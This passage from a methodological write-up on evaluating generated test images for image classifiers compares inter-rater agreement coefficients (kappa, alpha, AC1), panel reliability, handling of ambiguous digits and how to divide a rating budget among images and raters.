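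The ICC depends on the mix of images as well as on the raters. Suppose the variance is 0.8 among scores for the same image and also 0.8 between images. The ICC is then 0.5. If the tester removes the ugly images and the variance between images falls to 0.2, the ICC drops to 0.2, although the raters are as careful as before. The kappas depend even more strongly on the mix of images.

### Why kappa collapses when nearly every image is valid

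We calculated the coefficients in this table from Riccio and Tonella's counts. The table omits Cohen's kappa because different pairs of people judged different images.

| | DLFuzz, handwritten digits | DeepXplore, house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters accept | 99 | 52 |
| Both raters reject | 0 | 16 |
| Raters split | 1 | 32 |
| Observed agreement | 0.990 | 0.680 |
| Share of answers that accept, $p$ | 0.995 | 0.680 |
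| Expected agreement, Fleiss | 0.99005 | 0.565 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.005 | 0.26 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.000 | 0.27 |
| Expected agreement, AC1 | 0.00995 | 0.435 |
| AC1 | 0.99 | 0.43 |

The raters disagreed about only one of DLFuzz's digits and agreed 99% of the time, but their Fleiss' kappa was slightly below zero, which means they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. Two people who each accepted 99.5% of images at random would agree 99.005% of the time. Kappa is low here because it depends on whether raters reject the same images, and this batch contained almost no images to reject.

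The kappa value also depends on very few images. If both raters had rejected one of the 99 digits they accepted, observed agreement would still be 99%, but kappa would rise from −0.005 to 0.66.

So a kappa near zero can mean that raters can't tell valid images from invalid ones, or that they had no chance to show that they can. The house numbers include an example of the first kind:

| Generator (house numbers) | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 | If one rater rejects, chance that the other does too |
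|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | 73% | 0.02 | 0.63 | 18% |
| Sinvad | 74% | 0.19 | 0.62 | 35% |
| Feature Perturbations | 75% | 0.36 | 0.59 | 53% |
| DeepXplore | 68% | 0.26 | 0.43 | 50% |
| DeepJanus | 76% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 71% |

Raters rejected DLFuzz's house numbers 33 times, but both raters rejected the same image only three times. If each had rejected 16.5% of the images at random, both would have rejected the same image 2.7 times on average. Here the low kappa is a real warning, because one rater's rejection is almost no help in predicting whether another will reject the same image.

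DLFuzz and DeepJanus have nearly the same raw agreement, but DeepJanus scores much higher on kappa, while DLFuzz scores higher on AC1. A researcher who chose the coefficient after seeing the data could support either ranking.

### The dispute over AC1

Kilem Gwet, the statistician who proposed AC1, calls it a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa in *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*. The paradox is that kappa can be low even when agreement is high, as it was for DLFuzz's digits. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a much-cited study that Gwet co-authored, looked at diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients and favoured AC1. Menzner and Leidner also mention simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several kappas.

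Recent studies of AI output show why researchers like AC1. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had two people check whether 100 AI-written summaries were factual. The raters agreed on 92%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.292 and an AC1 of 0.910. On a smaller task with 14 items, agreement was 85.7%, kappa was zero and AC1 was 0.835. Rowe and colleagues attribute such zeros to one person giving the same answer every time, and they take the AC1 values as evidence of strong reliability.

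That seems too generous for the smaller task. Someone who gives the same answer 14 times may be right every time or may be inattentive, and the answers can't show which.

The main reply is *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023). If two raters accept images independently and each accepts a share $p$ of them, the amount AC1 subtracts for chance agreement, $2p(1-p)$, is the probability that they disagree. As a batch becomes more one-sided, chance agreement becomes more likely, but AC1 subtracts less for it. Vach and Gerke call this comparison counterintuitive.

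In their clearest example, two raters each accept 90% of the cases and agree on 80% of them. This is the lowest agreement possible with those acceptance rates, because the raters never reject the same case. Cohen's kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

The real raters of DLFuzz's house-number images agreed barely more than random raters would. Their AC1 was 0.63, and two people who each rejected 16.5% of the images at random would be expected to get 0.62.

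*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* accepts that raters sometimes guess, but it also finds that AC1 gives a biased estimate of that guessing. For example, if coin flips split half of the hard images, the 32 splits in DeepXplore's house numbers imply 64 hard images, but AC1's formula gives 87. Using 64 would raise the coefficient from 0.43 to 0.53.

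The assumption that unsure raters flip a fair coin is also doubtful. If they did, DLFuzz's 27 splits on house numbers would imply 54 hard images, and both raters would have rejected about 13 of those, but they both rejected only three. Unsure raters apparently lean towards naming a digit, which is unsurprising when the form offers ten digits and one way to reject.

As Vach and Gerke argue, the two coefficients measure different things, and AC1's advocates are right that a value of −0.005 does not prove careless rating. But AC1 adds little in the case that motivates it, since its value of 0.99 for DLFuzz's digits just repeats the 99% raw agreement. For an image panel, reporting kappa or alpha with the raw agreement seems more useful, provided the reader can also see how many images the raters rejected.

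### One rater or the whole panel

Every coefficient so far describes single answers, but testers use the combined answers of a panel, which are more reliable. Suppose that $r$ is the reliability of one rater, in the sense of ICC(1,1). Averaging $k$ raters leaves the differences between images as they are and divides the variance from raters by $k$. Substituting that into the formula for the ICC gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

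$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

The result is the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels of $k$ raters each.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, provide a real example, although it concerns documents, not images. They had 46 people grade how well documents answered search queries, from 0 to 4, with at least three people per document. Krippendorff's alpha for one person's grade was 0.571. With $k = 3$, the formula predicts

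$$R_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.571}{1 + 2 \times 0.571} = 0.80$$

Schmidt and colleagues calculated the reliability of the panel averages separately and got 0.802.

For accept-or-reject answers, Fleiss' kappa is nearly the same as ICC(1,1), so the formula also gives a rough forecast for image panels. The last column uses the document grades, and the HyNeA column uses the kappa of 0.336 that Weissl and colleagues report for their survey.

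| Raters averaged | DeepXplore's house numbers | HyNeA's survey | Document grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

A study should say whether the reliability it reports is for a single rater or for the whole panel. A tester who cites a reliability of 0.80 for a panel of three but has one person judge each new image will get judgments with a reliability of 0.57.

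The formula applies to averages, such as the share of raters who accept an image. Turning that share into a yes-or-no verdict loses some information, because a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote then count the same. The formula also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If they all make the same mistake about an image, the calculation counts the mistake as a real difference between that image and the others, and the estimated reliability goes up.

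### What "fair" agreement meant for HyNeA

Weissl and colleagues describe their kappa of 0.336 as "fair", while noting that there is no universally agreed scale. The word comes from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists its bands as slight (up to 0.20), fair (0.21 to 0.40), moderate (0.41 to 0.60), substantial (0.61 to 0.80) and almost perfect (above 0.80). It also reports that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary.

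Across both batches of the survey, HyNeA's raters gave approximately 222 Yes, 23 Unsure and 195 No answers. Random answers in those proportions would match 45% of the time, so a kappa of 0.336 means that two raters gave the same answer about 64% of the time. That rate is more useful than the label for judging whether the raters were good enough.

Much of that agreement reflected differences between generators. Raters answered yes 77.5% of the time for HyNeA's images and only 25% of the time for Mimicry's. If raters knew only which generator had made each image and answered yes at random at that generator's rate, they would still agree 57% of the time, giving a kappa of 0.21. Within a single generator's images, kappa was only about 0.16.

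This makes the survey better at comparing generators than at judging individual images. For picking out the good tests among HyNeA's images, the reliability of a ten-person average is about 0.65 by the Spearman–Brown formula, well below the 0.83 for the mixed batch.

Fixed labels also depend on which coefficient a researcher picks. On the Landis and Koch scale, agreement on DLFuzz's digits is poor by kappa and almost perfect by AC1. Vach and Gerke object to applying the scale to AC1 because the scale was made for kappa and AC1 usually gives higher values. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* repeats their warning, but researchers still use the scale for AC1. For example, *Mechanical axis image quality of the EOS imaging system*, a study of X-ray quality, states that kappa's thresholds can serve as a guideline for AC1.

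*AnyGroundBench* (2026), a set of labelled videos, shows how much the choice of agreement statistic can matter. A second person re-checked its quality-control decisions, most of which were "acceptable". For surgery videos, the two people agreed 83% of the time, and AC1 was 0.782, which counts as substantial. If the decisions were simply to accept or reject, those two numbers imply a Fleiss' kappa between about 0.1 and 0.3, which counts as slight or fair.

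Even within one study, the label for rater agreement depends on whether it describes single answers or panel averages. By the benchmarks that Schmidt and colleagues cite, the reliability of a single person's grades was below the level Krippendorff considers acceptable, while the reliability of the averaged grades was "good".

### What to report

With the full table of answers, readers can try other aggregation rules, calculate any agreement coefficient and see whether there were enough rejections to test the raters. For every generator, the table should list how many images got no acceptances, one, two and so on. If raters could answer Yes, No or Unsure, the table needs separate counts for each answer.

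Raw agreement and at least one coefficient should accompany the table. Fleiss' kappa is enough when every image has the same number of answers, and alpha handles missing answers and ordered scales. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting another as a check, which can be AC1. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth lines in teeth, reports a kappa alongside AC1 because AC1 has no thresholds of its own.

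Each figure also needs an interval, since a coefficient from 100 images is imprecise. A report on DeepXplore's house numbers could read:

Two raters judged each of 100 images. Both accepted 52, both rejected 16, and they disagreed on 32. Agreement was 68% (95% interval 58% to 76%), Fleiss' kappa was 0.26 (0.07 to 0.46) and AC1 was 0.43 (0.25 to 0.62).

These intervals were calculated for this report and treat the images as independent. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each pair of raters judged about ten images and one strict rater would affect all ten. A bootstrap can allow for this by drawing whole surveys at random, with repeats, a few thousand times and recalculating the coefficient each time to see how much it varies. Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the usual variance formula for Fleiss' kappa, which packages such as SPSS have adopted,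 is invalid for confidence intervals.

No method gives a trustworthy interval for kappa when no two raters reject the same image. If a tester resamples DLFuzz's 100 digits individually, more than a third of the samples contain only acceptances, which leaves kappa undefined, and nearly all the others give values between −0.02 and −0.005. This narrow range is misleading, because a single shared rejection would have raised kappa to 0.66. It is better to report the 99% agreement with its interval (95% to 99.8%) and say that the batch had too few invalid images to estimate kappa.

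It also helps to recalculate the coefficient without each rater in turn. Schmidt and colleagues did this, and alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581, so no single rater was responsible for the result.

### Raters can agree and all be wrong

Some images are ambiguous to everyone, so low agreement doesn't always mean the raters are bad. Raters can also agree and be wrong. James points out that agreement shows only how consistently people apply a scheme, and that it can be high because the instructions are biased or too simple. Tight deadlines can also raise agreement by pushing people towards superficial judgments, and similar experts may agree because they share a bias.

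Shared mistakes can even raise a panel's measured agreement. In the earlier example of raters who accept 95% of valid images and 20% of invalid ones, Fleiss' kappa is 0.59 if their mistakes are independent and 0.70 if they all accept the same tenth of the invalid images. On the Landis and Koch scale, agreement rises from moderate to substantial, although the panel accepts more invalid images.

No coefficient can detect this, because the formulas use only the raters' answers and never the correct ones. That takes known-answer images.

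## Images on which competent people disagree

Suppose 20 raters look at an altered image of a 5, and 11 call it a 5 while 9 call it a 6. Under majority rule the label is 5, so a system that answered 6 has failed. But another panel could easily choose 6. If 55% of all readers see a 5, a panel of three will choose 5 only 57% of the time. Twenty answers are too few to show which reading is more common, since the 95% confidence interval for the share who see a 5 runs from 34% to 74%.

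When raters disagree about an image, either some of them were careless or the image supports two readings. More careful raters would agree in the first case but still disagree in the second.

### Telling a careless rater from an ambiguous image

The pattern of answers is the easiest evidence to get. On a form with eleven options, careless clicks scatter across the options. If the image were clearly a 5 and nine people each clicked one of the ten wrong options at random, all nine would choose the same one in about one in a hundred million panels. A yes/no form can't provide this evidence because it has only one wrong answer.

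Three raters are too few to reliably tell an ambiguous image from a clear one that someone misread. If each rater misreads 5% of clear images, a panel of three splits on 14% of them. The panel splits 74% of the time on an image that 55% of people read as a 5 and 45% as a 6. But clear images are usually more common. If one image in ten is ambiguous in this way, only 37% of split votes come from ambiguous images, and the rest come from misread clear ones.

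Ten more raters will usually show whether an image is ambiguous or someone simply misread it. At least three of them will choose the less popular digit for 87% of such ambiguous images, but three or more will misread only 1% of clear ones. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* to relabel photographs from four well-known datasets. At least 11 people judged each object, and 11 more judged the ambiguous ones.

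The tester can also show the image to the same people again, after about fifty others. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) distinguishes variation between experts from variation in one expert's answers at different times, and an ambiguous digit can produce either kind. If each rater has a settled reading, nearly all 20 will repeat their answer. If everyone can see both digits and picks one afresh each time, only about half will. Careless raters also change their answers on clear digits, so the batch should also repeat some of those. A rater who always clicks 5 will look perfectly consistent, so detecting them requires images with known answers.

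The tester should compare how accurately the raters who said 5 and the raters who said 6 judged those 20 images. One person's 20 answers are too few to prove much, but nine people provide 180. If both groups get about 95% right, carelessness probably doesn't explain the split. If the raters who said 6 get only 60% right, the correct answer for the disputed image is probably 5.

Raters' reasons can also help distinguish real disagreement from mistakes. Two raters who disagree about a shape may both describe it sensibly, one saying "the loop is closed" and the other "the top bar is straight", while someone who misclicked will usually notice when asked to explain. Sometimes the reasons show that the image lacks the information needed to decide. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026), six dermatologists were given a comment box, and their difficulties with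 18 of the 270 skin images came from blur or other poor image quality.

Dawid and Skene's method for estimating rater errors can badly mislead here, because it assumes that every image has one true answer. Suppose that every rater tells a 5 from a 6 correctly 90% of the time, and that 11 raters call an image a 5 while 9 call it a 6. The method then puts the odds for the 5 at $(0.9/0.1)^{11-9} = 81$ to 1, or about 99% certainty. It considers only whether the image is a 5 and nine raters made a mistake, or a 6 and eleven did. It leaves out the possibility that the image is ambiguous and nobody made a mistake. *STABLEVAL* (2026), a method for evaluating AI systems with several judges, reports an ambiguity estimate for each item as well as each judge's pattern of errors.

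### Evidence from 20,000 doubtful digits

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated about 20,000 images of digits meant to make people disagree. Some lay on one network's boundary between two digits, and others led two networks to give different answers with high confidence. The researchers recruited 400 people to name the digits and excluded 154 who got fewer than 70% of the check images right. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers, about six per image.

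Raters disagreed on more than half of the images, but fewer may be ambiguous, because a single slip among six answers counts as disagreement. If raters slipped on 5% of answers, 26% of perfectly clear digits would show some disagreement, and if they slipped on 10%, 47% would.

Other results are harder to explain by carelessness. People took longer over images they disagreed on (a rank correlation of 0.55), whereas someone clicking at random has no reason to slow down. A model trained on everyone's answers was also trained further on each person's data. This made it about five percentage points more accurate at predicting that person's answers, with improvements for 241 of the 246 people. A habit of favouring one button would be predictable too, but together with the response times, the improvement suggests that many people interpret the images in their own consistent way.

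People disagreed about which of the two digits they saw in more than 35% of the images meant to look like both 1 and 7, or both 4 and 9, but in fewer than 3% of those meant to look like both 1 and 8.

### Why failure search produces ambiguous images

The generator in the opening example stopped when the system's confidence was 0.46 for 5 and 0.49 for 6. Nothing required it to continue to a clearer 6 or go back to a clearer 5. Weißl and colleagues deliberately aim for equal confidence, and Merabishvili and colleagues describe boundary testing as a search of "regions of near-ambiguity".

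An image that is ambiguous for the system may not be ambiguous to people. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an image $x$ truly ambiguous if $P(c \mid x) > 0$ for more than one class $c$, where the probabilities describe the image itself and don't depend on any model. Taken literally, this definition includes images with only a 0.1% chance of a second reading, so a tester needs a cut-off.

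If a weak system's decision boundary runs outside the zone where people are unsure, the system misclassifies the images between the boundary and that zone even though people find them clear, and these are the failures most worth finding. A well-trained system's boundary should run through the ambiguous zone, so a search that stops at the boundary will return more images on which people disagree.

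Raters' answers about Mimicry's digits were almost evenly split, with 46% naming the original digit and 42% naming the digit Mimicry was steering towards. For DeepJanus, the figures were 69% and 9%. These are averages, so they don't show whether individual images divided people or whether nearly half of Mimicry's images had clearly become the other digit.

The system's uncertainty does not reliably identify ambiguous images. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 ordinary test digits on which a standard network was least certain and found that only 18 were potentially ambiguous. In the study by Wei and colleagues, one network's uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.08 with human disagreement. The correlation rose to 0.74 after training on human answers.

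Failures can also cluster on difficult images when no generator is involved. Cino and colleagues found 823 skin images that all of their networks misclassified, when independent errors would have produced at most three. They showed the dermatologists 190 difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Fleiss' kappa among the dermatologists was 0.275 on the difficult images and 0.456 on the others. An earlier study, *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024), found a similar link. In one set of cases, an AI system's top three guesses included the right condition 82% of the time when a panel of dermatologists was unanimous and 63% when they all disagreed. Dermatologists' own accuracy fell from 92% to 62%.

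### Forcing a label, dropping the image or keeping the split

If the digit must be given a single label, it is labeled a 5, and the tester reports a failure that nine of 20 competent readers would dispute. Developers who retrain on that image with that label train the system to treat those nine readers' answers as wrong.

Majorities can also be wrong on questions that have a verifiable answer. The dermatologists' majority diagnosis matched the recorded label for only 45 of 152 difficult skin images, compared with 49 of 74 other images. Mislabelling is an unlikely explanation, because Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 difficult images, and tissue examination had confirmed 245 of those labels.

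Dropping the disputed image avoids claiming a fault that may not exist, but it changes the reported validity rate and can hide hazards. It also discards 20 answers the tester has already paid for.

Keeping the split means labelling the image "55% 5, 45% 6". Peterson, Battleday and colleagues did this for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), using 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. They argue that a single label is the best training target only if every other class has a probability of zero. Networks trained on the full distributions were slightly more accurate than those trained on single labels (84.5% against 83.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images) and much less confident when wrong. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argued that the distribution is the correct target and that a single label only approximates it.

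The form that raters fill in can also bias the distribution of their answers. Penquitt and colleagues showed raters a proposed class for each object, then collected a small set of answers without proposals for comparison. The proposed class received extra votes for kitchen objects, but proposals had little or no effect in KITTI, a set of street scenes. A statistical correction removed up to about half of the bias.

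### Scoring a system against the split

Entropy measures how divided the raters are:

$$H = -0.55\log_2 0.55 - 0.45\log_2 0.45 \approx 0.99 \text{ bits}$$

Entropy is 0 when a panel is unanimous, 0.29 bits when it splits 19–1, and 1 bit when it splits evenly between two digits, so this image is about as contested as a two-way choice can be.

To score the system, let $p(c)$ be the share of raters who chose class $c$ and $q(c)$ the system's confidence in it. The score is the cross-entropy, which Peterson and colleagues also used:

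$$S = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 q(c)$$

Lower is better. The best possible score is the entropy itself, 0.99, which a system gets by matching the raters exactly. The table compares five invented systems:

| Confidence in 5 | Confidence in 6 | System's answer | Verdict if the label is forced to 5 | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 5 | Correct | 0.99 |
| 0.46 | 0.49 | 6 | Failure | 1.08 |
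| 0.97 | 0.02 | 5 | Correct | 2.56 |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 6 | Failure | 3.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 8 | Failure | 6.64 |

With a forced label, the system in the second row fails and the one in the third row passes, although the second system's output is far closer to how people read the image. The system that confidently answers 8 is wrong however the image is labelled, and dropping the image from the test would hide that failure.

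The gap of 0.09 between the top two rows means little on one image. Even a system that perfectly matched the whole population of readers would score about 0.04 bits above the entropy on average, because 20 raters are only a sample. Scores are more useful as averages over many images. The tester also needs to set a minimum value for $q$, such as 0.01. Otherwise, one misclick on a class to which the system gives zero confidence would make the score infinite.

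*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that scores of this kind measure how well a system's output matches the human distribution, not how good its decisions are. A system that reports 55% and 45% still has to decide what to do with the form it is reading.

A second rule can score the decision to answer or ask for help. Suppose the penalty for an answer is the share of raters who disagree with it, and the penalty for passing the image to a person is fixed at 0.2. On the 11–9 image, the penalty is 0.45 for answering 5, 0.55 for answering 6 and 0.2 for asking for help. On a digit that 19 of 20 people read as a 5, the penalty for answering 5 is only 0.05, so answering is better than asking for help. The 0.2 should reflect how burdensome a human check is compared with a mistake.

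### What "unsure" answers measure

Weissl and colleagues calculate an ambiguity score for each generator in HyNeA's survey as the share of "Unsure" answers. They prefer a low score because frequent uncertainty may mean that images fall outside the valid domain. The score was 2.5% for HyNeA and 7.5% for both Mimicry and GIFTbench, although GIFTbench's figure comes from just three "Unsure" answers.

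This score can miss ambiguity completely. All 20 people who looked at the altered 5 might have been sure of their answers, in which case the score would be 0% unsure despite 0.99 bits of disagreement.

Something similar seems to have happened in the survey. Only about 5% of all answers were "Unsure", but two raters gave different answers about the same image roughly 36% of the time. Pairs that included an "Unsure" can account for at most 11 percentage points of that, so in at least a quarter of all pairs, one rater said the object was there and the other said it wasn't. Weissl and colleagues note that low agreement can come from poor responses or from images that are hard to interpret, but the published totals aren't detailed enough to separate the two causes.

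The wording of instructions can help stop raters from reporting doubt as an error. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023) told people checking existing labels to report an error only if they thought the label was wrong, not because the image was ambiguous.

### Bad tests or tests of doubt

Researchers disagree about whether ambiguous images belong in a test set. Riccio and Tonella's definition of validity excludes them by requiring a confident label, and the 2018 bird-or-bicycle contest accepted only images on which every rater was certain. If an image has two readings and no single correct answer, choosing either one isn't a mistake.

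Weiss and colleagues consider images on which competent people disagree necessary for testing whether a system can signal doubt. They give the example of a scan that doesn't contain enough information to show whether a patient has cancer. A system that recognises this can report a probability, and the patient can decide whether to have more tests.

The tool AmbiGuess is designed to make ambiguous images. It trains a generative model on only two classes, such as the digits 5 and 6, and forces them into separate clusters with a gap between them. It then generates images from the gap and keeps those whose estimated probabilities for the two classes are close.

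They used these images to compare 16 supervisors, which are programs that monitor a recognition model and flag answers that may be unreliable. The table gives results for three of them on handwritten digits. Each figure is the chance that the supervisor rates a random problem image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Supervisor | Ambiguous digits | Pictures of clothing |
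|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's confidences | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Autoencoder (how badly a second network redraws the image) | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| MDSA (how unusual the model's internal activity is) | 0.31 | 0.98 |

A tester who had thrown out all ambiguous images would choose the autoencoder because it is perfect at spotting a shirt among the digits, but it is only slightly better than guessing at spotting a digit that can be read two ways. This is a strong argument for keeping ambiguous images.

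This evidence is weaker than it could be because no panel checked the images. The class probabilities came from AmbiGuess itself, and Weiss and colleagues' review found an image meant to be ambiguous between 0 and 1 that most people would call a 0. The recognition models were also trained on similar ambiguous images, so the supervisors might do worse with a model trained without them.

Ambiguous images are less useful if nothing like them occurs in practice. Weiss and colleagues note that a vehicle could plausibly be either a pickup or an SUV, but that it is hard to imagine one that could be either an SUV or a bicycle. People do write digits that could be a 5 or a 6, so such digits are worth including in tests.

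Both sides are right, because an image that splits 20 raters 11–9 between 5 and 6 shouldn't count as a misclassification when the system gives either answer, but it is a good test of whether the system is appropriately unsure. A tester can therefore report contested images separately, using a cut-off chosen in advance, such as at least 20 raters with at least a quarter choosing the second most common reading.

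Human disagreement is a less suitable target when the correct answer depends on a fact that people cannot see in the image. For example, a system might correctly detect a real tumour when six dermatologists disagree about whether it is there. Scoring the system against their split would penalise it for being right. A biopsy can settle that case, but a generated skin image has no patient to biopsy, so the tester has only the panel's answers.

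## How many images, how many raters and what it costs

Twenty raters can show that an image is ambiguous, but few testers can afford 20 raters for every image. A tester who can buy 900 ratings could have three people judge each of 300 images or 20 people judge each of 45. The better choice depends on how much images and raters vary and what each costs.

### Three sources of uncertainty

Suppose a tester wants to know what share of a generator's images people accept as valid. A repeat of the study would give a slightly different answer, for three reasons:

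- The generator would produce other images, some easier to recognise than the last ones.
- Other raters would take part, some of them stricter.
- Single answers are noisy, because even the same rater can slip or see a doubtful shape differently the next time.

Let $\sigma_I^2$ be the variance between images, meaning how much they differ in the share of all raters who would accept them. Let $\sigma_W^2$ be the variance among different people's answers about the same image, which combines differences between raters with noise in single answers. If $N$ images get $K$ answers each and every answer comes from a different person, the average has the variance

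$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{NK}$$

More images reduce both terms, but more raters per image reduce only the second.

In the study by Riccio and Tonella, two raters judged each of 100 house-number images generated by DeepXplore. They disagreed on 32 images, and the overall acceptance rate was 68%. A pair of opposite answers has a variance of 0.5, so the variance within images, $\sigma_W^2$, is about 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16. The total variance is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.218, which leaves about 0.058 for the variance between images, $\sigma_I^2$. The 95% margin of error on the acceptance rate is then ±7.3 percentage points. Using 200 images with two raters each would reduce it to ±5.1 points. With the original 100 images, even an unlimited number of raters would not reduce it below ±4.7 points.

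### The best number of raters for a fixed budget

Let $c_I$ be the cost of producing one image and $c_R$ the cost of one rating. A budget $B$ pays for $N = B/(c_I + K c_R)$ images. Substituting this into the variance gives

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma_I^2 + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{K}\right)(c_I + K c_R)$$

After multiplying out the brackets, only two terms depend on $K$. The term $K\sigma_I^2 c_R$ grows with each extra rater, and $\sigma_W^2 c_I / K$ shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of raters is

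$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_I}{c_R} \times \frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_I^2}}$$

Extra raters are worth paying for when images are expensive or when people often disagree about the same image.

Weissl and colleagues paid about $2 for a survey of 22 generated images, or 9 cents per rating. HyNeA took an average of 64 to 98 seconds per ImageNet image, depending on the system under test. Assuming a suitable graphics processor costs $2 an hour, an image that takes 90 seconds costs 5 cents, about 0.55 times the cost of a rating. Kappa within one generator's images was only about 0.16, so the variance within images is about 5.25 times the variance between them. The formula then gives $K = \sqrt{0.55 \times 5.25} \approx 1.7$.

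The next table shows what $100 would buy at these prices, with raters who accept 77.5% of the images, as they did for HyNeA.

| Raters per image | Images | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 709 | ±3.1 |
| 2 | 431 | ±3.0 |
| 3 | 309 | ±3.1 |
| 5 | 198 | ±3.3 |
| 10 | 104 | ±4.0 |

One, two or three raters per image give almost the same margin, so the tester can choose among them for other reasons. Three raters allow a majority verdict on each image and a check on agreement, while one rater allows neither. Ten raters are wasteful for this purpose. HyNeA's survey collected about ten answers on each of the generator's 20 images, for a margin of at best 9 points. Two answers on each of 100 images would have taken about the same number of ratings and given a margin of about 6 points.

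The best number of raters per image rises when images are expensive. At HyNeA's slowest settings, some images took up to 20 minutes, or 67 cents at the assumed price, and at that price the best number is six. If the images already exist, $c_I$ is zero and the best number is one. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this with real ratings of documents. Studies with one rating on each of $n$ documents gave consistently more stable results than studies with two ratings on each of $n/2$.

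All of this applies to an average over many images. A tester who will retrain a system on particular images needs a reliable verdict on each one, and should instead choose $K$ based on the error rates of the aggregation rule.

### When the same few people judge everything

The formula for the best $K$ assumes that every answer comes from a new person. If only $R$ different people take part and each judges an equal share of the images, differences between raters need a term of their own:

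$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{NK}$$

Here $\sigma_R^2$ measures how much raters differ in strictness, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the remaining noise in single answers. Adding images doesn't shrink the middle term. Suppose that raters' personal acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the same three people judge every image, the margin can't fall below 11 points, however many images there are. With 249 raters, as in the study by Guimarães and Perona, differences in strictness alone would produce a margin of 1.2 points.

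This problem affects comparisons between generators less if the same people judge both. A strict rater lowers both scores, which removes much of the effect from the difference between them. This is another reason to trust HyNeA's lead over Mimicry more than either generator's own score.

### What studies of safety ratings found

The main recent studies of how to divide a fixed number of ratings concern opinions about text. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fitted a simulator to five sets of human ratings and used it to create two imaginary AI models. One answers every item as human raters would, and the other mixes 30% random noise into its answers. They looked for the smallest total number of ratings at which a significance test could tell the two models apart, and for the $K$ that gave the clearest result at that total.

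The study compared the models on several measures. Majority-vote accuracy is how often a model's most common answer matches the raters'. Total variation is the distance between the model's whole distribution of answers and the raters'.

| Ratings | Majority-vote accuracy: total, best $K$ | Total variation: total, best $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500, 1 | 1,000, 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000, 1 | 500, 80 |
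| Offensiveness across 21 countries | 2,500, 2 | 1,000, 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 options | 250, 1 | 250, 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 options | 500, 100 | 250, 240 |

One or two raters per item were best for majority votes in four of the five cases, but the best number for whole distributions was always at least 40. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) had also found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible.

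Korn and Welty (2026), summarising the finding for a general audience in *Building better AI benchmarks*, warn that one to five raters per item are often not enough and recommend more than ten to capture the range of opinion. That advice makes little sense for a tester who only needs majority verdicts, because their own results for majority votes mostly favour one or two raters.

The large values of $K$ also depend on the choice of statistic. For total variation, p-values were lowest with 40 to 240 raters per item, but confidence intervals were narrowest with one to eight.

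In the 2025 simulator, a rater's answers about different items are independent of each other. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real ratings and keeping track of who had given them. In the chatbot data, all 123 raters had judged all 350 conversations, so the researchers could draw a group of raters and use the same group for every conversation. In the toxicity data, the same people had judged all 20 comments in a batch, so the researchers kept each batch intact.

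Tracking raters made significant results harder to obtain. For one measure of the distance between distributions, the best $K$ rose from 40 to 100 for chatbot safety and from 9 to 20 for toxicity. The study tested no $K$ above 100, so the best $K$ for chatbot safety may be higher. For majority-vote accuracy, the best $K$ stayed at 40 for chatbot safety and 1 for toxicity, but toxicity needed 2,500 total ratings instead of 500. The best $K$ of 40 is surprising because the 2025 simulation found a best $K$ of 1 for the same conversations. Evidently the best $K$ depends a good deal on how researchers simulate the raters.

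The general lesson about raters applies to images too. Testers who ignore that the same people judged many images will overstate the precision of their results. The specific numbers are much less likely to apply.

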